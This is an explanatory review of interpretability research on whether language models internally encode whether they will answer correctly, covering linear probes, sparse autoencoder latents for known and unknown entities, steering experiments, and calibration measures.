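# Can AI models internally represent the limits of their own competence?

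## What it means for a model to represent its own limits

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it trains on a very large body of text, its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network, come to store a great many facts, though they cover some subjects better than others. When a question goes beyond what the weights store, the model can still hallucinate, which means giving a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. At other times it abstains, which means declining to answer because of doubt or lack of knowledge. Since about 2022, a growing body of research has asked whether anything inside the network carries information about what the model can and cannot do reliably.

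Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. But when they gave it only the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, it continued with "pickleball".

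The two questions differ by one word, and nothing in the spelling of "Batkin" marks it as a name the model has no facts about. So the difference in the answers has to come from something the network computes after it reads the name. Perhaps the network simply retrieves facts about Jordan and none about Batkin. Perhaps an internal state marks a name as familiar or unfamiliar, or represents something closer to "this question is one I can answer". A name can be familiar to a model even when the model can't answer the question. For example, when the same researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

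### From a question to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the question into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that what the network has computed at "Michael" can reach "Jordan", and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which carries their results to the next layer. The value of that sum for a given token at a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation, and is usually a few thousand numbers long. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

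How models recall facts about people, films or songs is fairly well understood. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced the process in Gemma 2, a family of Google models with downloadable weights. Early attention heads gather the pieces of a name into the name's last token. Later heads extract the requested attribute, such as a birthplace, and move it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The last token of the name and the last token of the whole question are therefore natural places to look for a sign of what the model knows, and most experiments in this field measure at one or the other.

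But the few thousand numbers in a hidden state have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent. Their working assumption is that many properties correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, so that moving further in one direction means more of that property. This holds for some properties and fails for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists days of the week among the failures, since models arrange them in a circle. It concludes that a claim that a property corresponds to a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset.

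### Four tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. To build one that predicts whether an answer is right, a researcher runs the model on thousands of questions, saves the hidden state at a fixed position and layer, records whether each answer was right, and fits one weight to each number in the hidden state. The probe then estimates the probability that an answer is right as p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, a 2026 paper on errors that probes catch but stated confidence misses, explains that researchers keep the classifier simple because a more flexible one could score well by learning complicated boundaries that match no direction in the model. Even a simple probe can score well by memorising particular words.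 *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, which is to give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those equally well. The choice of property to probe for matters just as much. In an example from Lee and colleagues, probes on a model of the board game Othello reached 62 to 75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white, but 99% at telling the player's own pieces from the opponent's.

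A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained without labels to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b, with nearly all the a's at zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it. To find latents that respond to unfamiliar names, Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent by the share of unknown names on which it is active minus the share of known ones. A latent active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The highest-scoring latent was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and a counterpart was active on LeBron James.

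Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state partway through a run (h + αd), then lets the remaining layers finish. Adding the "unknown name" direction made Gemma 2 decline a question about a famous basketball player. However, Ferrando and colleagues used additions about twice as long as the hidden state itself, and moving the state so far from its usual range may produce behaviour that never occurs without intervention.

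Interchange avoids part of that problem, because the model produced the inserted value itself. The researcher copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. Using a closely related method, Lindsey and colleagues took the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with Austin, suppressed the features for Texas, and switched on the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland. The model then wrote Sacramento. Researchers can also copy values between layers. *Before the Word* (2026) cites an experiment on two-step questions in which moving a late hidden state back to an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the model's wrong answers.

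### Four claims that often run together

The statement "The model knows that it doesn't know who Michael Batkin is" contains at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is not necessarily evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, a model represents its limits if an outside observer can predict from its hidden state whether it will get a question right. Any internal state that allows this is a competence signal. This standard is easy to meet. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", and points out that on the loosest meaning a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The paper distinguishes between carrying information, having it in a usable format, and using it.

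A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. *Representation in large language models*, a 2025 paper on what should count as a representation, discusses the philosopher Harding's version of this condition: the system must use the information to perform the task. A probe can't establish that, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked SAE latents once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false output was to it. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared on both lists. Deleting latents that appeared on both flipped the model's output on 13 to 27% of statements. Deleting an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. They studied truth rather than competence, but any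 competence signal could have the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. The gap can also be wide. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value 74% of the time from runs in which the model had just output a wrong one.

Representing competence is separate from reporting it. A model might abstain more often on questions it would get wrong, yet be unable to give a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right. It might also base a reasonable estimate on the wording of the question, without using the competence signal. Finding both a signal and a stated confidence in the same model therefore doesn't show that one produces the other. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds information about correctness and stated confidence throughout the network, including at positions where intervening doesn't change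 the stated number.

The most ambitious claim is that the information is about the model itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They noted that such a model might be learning how hard the question is in general instead of whether it has the answer itself. General difficulty predicts success quite well but is not information specific to the model. Some researchers therefore require privileged access, meaning information about the model that an observer could not get equally well from the input or the model's behaviour. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, go further and require a second-order representation, an internal state that is about another internal state. They give the example of sentiment analysis, where a model relies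 on its hidden states to label a film review as negative, but nobody takes this as evidence that it is examining those states.

These claims don't form a strict hierarchy. A simple familiarity signal could make the model abstain, and so be in use, even if the model can't report it and nothing in the network represents it as a fact about the model.

### Three kinds of limit

Some questions can't be answered by anyone. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 1,032 of them from sites such as Quora, keeping only those that three annotators agreed were unanswerable. They sorted a sample into five groups: matters of taste (27%), open scientific questions (25%), philosophical puzzles (23%), speculation about the future (15%) and arithmetic with an undetermined quantity (10%). A typical question is "What will the fastest form of transportation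 be in 2050?" Most people could tell that it is unanswerable without knowing anything about the model being asked. A model that does well on such questions can recognise a type of question, which is useful, but this is poor evidence that it represents anything about itself.

A missing fact is different, because the answer exists and another model may be able to give it. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, calls this category model-specific unknown knowledge and separates it from what is unknown to humans. Here the wording of the question is a much weaker clue to whether the model can answer. "Where is Benedict located?" is an ordinary question with an ordinary answer (Hubbard County), and whether a given model can supply it depends on what that model learned from its training data. Most research on competence signals deals with missing facts.

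A model's limits also include tasks it can't carry out, such as a long multiplication or a repair to a large program. Success at a task depends on a series of steps rather than on whether a single item is present in the weights. Most of those steps haven't happened when the model reads the request, so an estimate made at that point (in-advance confidence) is a forecast of the model's own performance. The limit also changes with circumstances, since a model that fails at multiplication in one pass may succeed when it can write out the steps or run a calculator. A model could have a signal for missing facts without having one for tasks it can't do. Ferrando and colleagues think their own finding may be specific to the recall of facts.

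### How researchers label the limit

To train a probe or test a model's confidence, researchers need to know which questions are beyond the model. No existing source lists these questions, so researchers identify them from the model's behaviour. A common method is to ask the model the same question 20 times and calculate the fraction of correct answers, which is 0.7 if 14 are correct. A setting called temperature is kept above zero so that the choice of tokens is partly random. Kadavath and colleagues use a fraction of this kind directly as the label.

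Others turn the fraction into categories, but their cut-offs vary, so the same behaviour can get different labels. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. Under the rule in *BARREL* (2025), the question would normally count as known, since one correct answer among the samples is enough. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) draws ten answers and requires seven right for "known" and seven wrong for "unknown", so three right answers would make the question unknown. *When to Trust Context* (2025) has four tiers, and 30% is the lowest score that counts as "maybe known". Rules that discard the middle cases also make a probe's task easier, because only clear successes and failures remain. A good score on those may not carry over to the questions where a warning would help most.

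Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) present the most careful scheme of this family in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. For each question, they write ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. They collect the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for every prompt, 170 answers in all. A fact is highly known if the most likely answer is right for all ten prompts, maybe known if it is right for only some, weakly known if only random samples are ever right, and unknown if none of the answers is right. For Google's PaLM 2-S, 24% of facts were highly known, 23% maybe known, 17% weakly known and 36% unknown.

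Taking more samples reduces the chance of marking a question unknown when the model can sometimes answer it. If a model's true success rate on a question is 5%, 20 independent samples will contain no correct answer about 36% of the time, and a "never right" rule will mark the question unknown. With 160 samples, that almost never happens. More sampling doesn't always help, though. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model knows an answer perfectly by an internal measure but is still very unlikely to produce it even once. Sampling can also credit a model with knowledge it lacks, since a model can correctly guess a footballer's position or a singer's genre without knowing anything about the person.

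The labels apply only to the model tested. PaLM 2-S did not know 36% of the facts, but another model might know some of them, so a researcher who switches models has to label the facts again. The labels also depend on the prompt. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, PaLM 2-S answered Belmopan after some sets of examples and Punta Gorda, the correct answer, after others. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this prompt-sensitive knowledge, which a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. Adding a relevant document to the prompt can also let a model answer a question it would otherwise fail. The labels therefore measure a limit of the model together with a prompt and a sampling method, and should not be treated as a fixed inventory of what the weights contain.

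### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose a probe, or the model itself, gives each question a score for how likely the model is to succeed. There are two ways to judge these scores, and they can give completely different results.

Discrimination is the degree to which successes get higher scores than failures. Suppose three right answers scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones scored 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher score in five, and the exception is 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, which here is five out of six, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all five would leave the AUROC at 0.83.

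Calibration is how closely the scores match actual success rates. The five scores above average 0.56, close to the model's 60% success rate. Halving them lowers the average to 0.28, which is far too low. To summarise calibration over many questions, Kadavath and colleagues sort the scores into ten equal-sized groups, measure the gap between score and success rate in each group, and average the gaps.

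A model that always reports 90% confidence and succeeds 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 points. It also discriminates at chance, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, and a tie counts as half. If it reported 60% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated but still wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. By contrast, when Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict its own success on trivia questions and then tested it on mathematics and code, its predictions still separated much of what it could do from what it couldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a set of labelled examples from the new subject can be enough to rescale the scores, while no rescaling will improve a bad ordering.

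A high AUROC does not show what signal a probe is using. If a test mixes easy questions about celebrities with hard ones about minor officials, a probe that detects only how famous the subject is will still rank most pairs of questions correctly.

### The main views

Some researchers think models encode their chances of success. For example, *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) predicts correctness from hidden states taken before the model writes any of its answer. Some also propose a mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, suggest that latents for known and unknown names may be a form of self-knowledge. Sceptics accept that the signal in these hidden states predicts success but think it tracks something that usually accompanies correctness, such as successful recall or output consistency (how concentrated the model's answers are on a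 single option, right or wrong). Critics such as Singh and colleagues argue that even an accurate signal would not amount to self-knowledge unless the model also represented its own internal states as such.

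## The case that models encode whether they will answer correctly

Researchers can predict fairly well whether a model's answer will be right from its hidden states before it writes the first word. They have done this with models from several developers, on questions about trivia, geography, birth years, mathematics and code. Kadavath and colleagues began this work with Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and introduced two measures that later papers still use.

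### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) needs no extra training. The model answers a question, then sees the question again with its own answer and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to (A). When the prompt contained no worked examples, the values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With twenty examples they were reasonably calibrated, and the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. If the model has named James Monroe once and Thomas Jefferson twice as the third US president, that is some evidence against Monroe.

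Judging an answer that already exists is partly a matter of checking a claim about the world. P(IK), the probability that "I know", is instead predicted without showing the model an answer. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then added a value head, a small extra output that gives a probability at the last token of the question, and trained it on these labels. The training also adjusted the rest of the model's weights, so some of the signal may come from the training rather than the original model.

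On trivia questions it had not seen, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.86 and was well calibrated. With no further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and 0.61 on LAMBADA (completing story passages). Calibration was especially bad on LAMBADA, where the probabilities were low for almost every item, whether or not the model could complete it. Trivia had evidently taught the value head only part of what it could learn, because training on all of these tasks except GSM8K raised the AUROC to 0.88 on Python, 0.85 on LAMBADA and 0.75 on GSM8K.

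More surprisingly, P(IK) changed when text was added to the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. Placing the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although P(IK) training had included only questions without added text. On GSM8K, hints containing more of a correct solution raised P(IK) more, while hints from a different problem lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised P(IK), but less than correct ones did. If P(IK) only measured how obscure a question sounds, it would not have changed, because the question stayed the same.

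### A probe that reads only the question

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat these experiments because the models and code were private. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore looked for the signal in six downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They did not change the models' weights and used about the simplest probe possible.

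They gave the model each question with three worked examples, saved its hidden state at the question's last token, and let it answer at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most likely next token. Instead of fitting a weight to each number in the hidden state, they averaged the states from questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted:

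w = μ_right − μ_wrong

The vector w points from the average "wrong" state to the average "right" one. To score a new question with hidden state h, they measured how far h lies along that direction, starting from the midpoint between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ = ½(μ_right + μ_wrong)

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with the hidden state (3.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so its score is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. The positive sign puts it on the "right" side. The score is not a probability, but AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the questions.

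Performance also depended on the layer. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The researchers set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the best layer for each model, which was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

They then applied the direction they had found on TriviaQA, unchanged, to other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text. A separate OpenAI model produced this summary, so it contained no information about the model under test. They also asked each model to state, as a percentage, how likely it was to answer correctly (its verbal confidence). The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

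| Test questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Text-only classifier | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
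| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier predicted correct answers better than the hidden states did for five of the six models. The hidden states did better when the subject changed. The classifier had presumably learned which trivia topics a model tends to get wrong, which helps little with birth years. A more flexible version built from decision trees fits this explanation, scoring up to 0.90 on trivia but only 0.52 to 0.62 on birth years. The direction's scores fell much less. Verbal confidence was usually close to useless. The one large exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where its stated percentages scored 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

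The probe also needed little data. About 160 questions were enough for a solid result, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of nearly 49,000. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that correctness corresponds to a direction, since such a simple probe should need far more examples to find a complicated pattern.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions lay at the far negative end of the direction, below the questions the models tried and got wrong. The researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so part of this link was built in. But that can't explain why these replies scored lower than ordinary mistakes. It looks as if the direction captures something like confidence, and models say "I don't know" only when it is very low. The extreme cases among the birth-year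 questions fit this reading. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A. A. Milne also scored high, although the model got his birth year wrong. It was only ten years off, giving 1892 instead of 1882.

It may be wrong to call this *the* correctness direction. Most of the directions computed from the smaller question sets were nearly at right angles to each other, so they had almost nothing in common. A direction computed from medal questions may therefore reflect something particular to medal questions. TriviaQA's direction worked best on other question sets, probably because its questions are so varied that no narrow cue works for all of them. The cut-off between "will succeed" and "will fail" also transferred poorly. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ordered the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but the cut-off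 chosen on trivia classified only 50% of them correctly. A direction and cut-off computed from the city questions classified 77% correctly. The scores would also be much the same if the direction tracked how easily the model recalls a fact, or how hard the question is for anybody.

### Mathematics and code

On GSM8K math questions, the trivia direction's predictions were close to chance for every model. Even at the best layer for those questions, the AUROC never exceeded 0.68. Either the hidden states hold little information about success at mathematics before the model starts solving a problem, or they hold it in a direction that can't be found from trivia questions.

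Most of the later evidence favours the second explanation. That explanation would also fit the results of *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025), which used probes that read answers after the model had written them. Those probes detected errors well but generalised only between tasks that draw on similar skills.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics problems, still reading the hidden state before the model had written anything. Averaged over three problem sets, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 for one Qwen model specialised in mathematics and 0.79 for another. A classifier that used only which words each problem contained scored 0.64 and 0.68, respectively. One of the three sets had just 30 problems, so the averages are imprecise, but the probes' averages are well above the 0.50 to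 0.60 that the trivia direction achieved.

The same paper found a limit that matters more for current models, which usually reason at length before they answer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, from low to high, its accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the AUROC of the linear question-only probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Longer reasoning may leave more of the outcome undecided when the model finishes reading the problem, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting. Some of the information was apparently still there, but no longer along a single direction. The flexible probe did worse than the linear one, however, at predicting the model's success rate instead of a simple pass or fail.

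Probes find a similar signal for code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and ran its code against each task's tests. About 40% of the programs passed. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted which would pass with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, since longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks. When Di Cicco removed the part of each number in the hidden state that length could predict, the probe's AUROC fell only to 0.84. But length is a weak control. On tasks from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word counts could reach 0.86 for one model, against 0.91 at best for a probe. With code, then, much of what a probe detects may be visible in the task description.

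Other researchers have probed models after they start reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave 1,500 competition mathematics problems, half easy and half hard, to two 8-billion-parameter models. The probe averaged the hidden states of the last four tokens at chosen points in the reasoning. After four tokens, it predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that combined the model's uncertainty about its next token with the length of the text never did better than 0.59.

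Part of that 0.84 comes from telling easy problems from hard ones, since Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and only 32% of the hard ones. The AUROC at four tokens was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, and these lower figures better measure what the probe adds beyond difficulty. David also stopped every solution at 512 tokens, which reasoning models often exceed, so the probe may partly have learned which solutions would be cut off. Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so the hidden state at that point mostly reflects the problem itself. This suggests that the improvement over the trivia direction comes much more from training on mathematics than from the reasoning.

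Hidden states reveal more about whether a model will answer correctly once it is further into a solution. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether a chain of reasoning was correct with an AUROC of 0.79 from the first step and 0.95 at its best. The AUROC was 0.67 for the model's verbal confidence and 0.82 for agreement among several sampled solutions. The gap between hidden states and visible text appeared across nine models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

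One worry about such results is that the model may already have written most or all of its answer when the probe is applied. To avoid this, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) excludes every run that stated an answer within its first 48 tokens. The experiment used logic questions and a looped model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. In the remaining 412 runs, the probe scored 0.76, while surface features of the text were at chance (0.52). Only 45 of those runs ended in a wrong answer, so the size of the probe's advantage is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.37. A language model fine-tuned (trained further) to read the same text also did much better than the surface features, and predictions from the hidden states did not outperform it across different questions.

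Reasoning models may make poor use of this information. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that a probe could identify correct answers while the model was still reasoning, but the model often rechecked them unnecessarily.

### Facts a model holds but does not say

A probe that correctly predicts a wrong answer leaves open why the answer is wrong. The fact may be missing from the weights, or the model may have stored it and failed to produce it. *Inside-Out* offers a way to tell these cases apart, starting from a definition of knowledge that does not depend on any single answer. Take a question, collect many plausible answers, and pair every right one with every wrong one. Then, for some method of scoring answers,

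K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A K of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The scoring method can be external, using only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, or internal, using its hidden states. If an internal method gives a higher K than any external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of these pairs, P(True) in five, and a linear probe on the hidden states in all eight (K = 1). The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples.

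The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe gave a higher K than any external method for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40% but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so the amount of hidden knowledge seems to depend heavily on the model. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the list by hand, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it first even though it was not among the model's sampled answers.

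The researchers also tried to use this hidden knowledge by sampling 1,000 answers to each question and selecting the one the probe scored highest. This raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples. Most of the potential gain was missed because the model almost never generated the correct answers that the probe would have ranked first.

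Unlike a question-only probe, this probe is applied to the question together with a candidate answer. That makes it closer to a multiple-choice test, where people often recognise an answer they could not have come up with. The two kinds of probe can therefore give different results for the same fact without either being wrong. A question-only probe may correctly predict that Gemma will fail on the B58, while the other identifies the right answer from Gemma's hidden states. A low competence signal therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

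Evidence that doesn't depend on probes supports the same conclusion. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* found that when models answered wrongly or said they were unsure, the correct answer was often among the candidates with high probability. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the strongest ones have stored nearly all of them and fail mainly at recall. Letting the models think before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly, so a probe trained on quick answers will underestimate what a model can do with more time. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded a model's own rare correct answers made those answers reliable. It taught the model no new facts and worked only for those it could already produce occasionally.

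### Knowing how much there is to recall

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has any sense of how much it knows about a subject, which questions with a single answer don't test. The researchers invented diarists who each wrote between one and eight entries, with one to eight details per entry, such as the time of day. They fine-tuned models on the entries as separate documents, mixed with examples of the request "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order" and its correct answer. They held back the requests for 10% of the diarists and used half of those for the final test. The models had been trained on these diarists' entries, but not on how many each diarist had written.

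An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every entry without error and then stopped. Each diarist had between one and eight entries, with every total equally common, so a model that had memorised every entry but stopped at random would score about 12.5%. The smallest Flan-T5 model, an older Google design, scored 13% after training on 32,000 diarists. The 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT scored 92%. In general, small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones learned to recall the right number if the training set was large enough. Diarists with eight entries were no harder to recall than diarists with one.

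When the researchers merged each person's entries into a single training document, every model improved, and all the Flan-T5 models came close to a perfect score. Their trouble with separate entries must therefore have come from collecting them and detecting when the collection was complete, not from failing to memorize the text.

Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models know how much they know about a diarist. But a model might simply recall each entry from the one before it and stop when nothing comes next, without ever representing the total. Some of their further tests fit this explanation. Given the second entry to start from, the models went on to the third and fourth. When the prompt began with the last entry followed by the first, they went on to the second and third but eventually left some entries out, including the last. The experiment measured only the models'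 output, so it can't show whether the hidden states represented the total from the start. Probing the hidden states for the number of entries before the model writes the first one would test this directly.

The probing experiments show that a model's hidden states contain information about whether it will answer correctly, often before the answer begins. A simple weighted sum of the activations can extract much of this information. A transformer's own layers compute the same kind of weighted sum, so the rest of the network could use the information too.

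## The case that models have a mechanism for recognising what they know

Some researchers argue that identifiable parts of a model register whether it recognises a subject and influence whether it answers or abstains. This is a stronger claim than that a model's success can be predicted from its hidden states. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, one of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A 2026 audit reproduced the main Gemma results, then tested whether they explain how the model ordinarily behaves.

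### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata also lists attributes for each name, such as a player's birthplace and teams or a film's director and cast. The researchers started with the base version of Gemma 2, which is trained only to continue text, and had it complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by".

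A name counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got none right. The researchers discarded the rest. Lucky guesses lead to some wrong labels. The rule also labels names rather than individual questions, so a film can count as known because the model has its director and release date right, even if it would get the screenwriter wrong.

The researchers then scored each SAE latent by how much more often it was active on the last token of unknown names than on that of known names, or the reverse. To find latents that work for every kind of subject, they calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and used the lowest of the four. A latent that scored 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.2 on cities would therefore rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2%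 of tokens in ordinary text. The highest-scoring latents that remained were the known-entity latent and the unknown-entity latent.

In Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, separation between known and unknown entities improved up to about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The unknown-entity latent was active on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of these titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. At least 41% of the titles activated neither latent, so the pair is a fairly rough detector.

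Ferrando and colleagues checked whether these latents were only responding to unpredictable text, since the last word of a famous title is easier to guess than the last word of an obscure one. On a large sample of web text, the correlation between each latent's activation and the probability the model had given to the token was below 0.07 in all three models they tested.

### Steering refusals and recall

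To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained further to hold conversations and decline some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and added one latent's direction to the hidden states, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. With the unknown-entity direction, the model declined almost every question. With the known-entity direction, it declined slightly less often than usual and made up an answer about Wilson Brown, an invented player it had previously declined to discuss.

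They also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write anything along the unknown-entity direction. For a direction d of length 1, written as a row of numbers, this means replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W_new = W − W dᵀd

The edited model declined far less often. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-entity direction increased refusals and removing it from the weights reduced them, but adding the known-entity direction did not reduce them.

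The effect of steering also depends on its strength. Without steering, the chat model answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, although the name counts as unknown. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500 it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced a garbled instruction about baseball. The main experiments used strengths between 400 and 550.

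Ferrando and colleagues also looked at how the latents affect the later attention heads that extract facts from a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, for example, one of these heads promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. This suggests that when the model doesn't recognise a name, the heads attend to it less and so extract fewer facts.

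The researchers compared this effect with that of ten randomly chosen latents. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten did in Gemma 2 2B and more than all ten did in Llama. In the larger Gemma, it beat only one, and the second-best unknown-entity latent did better.

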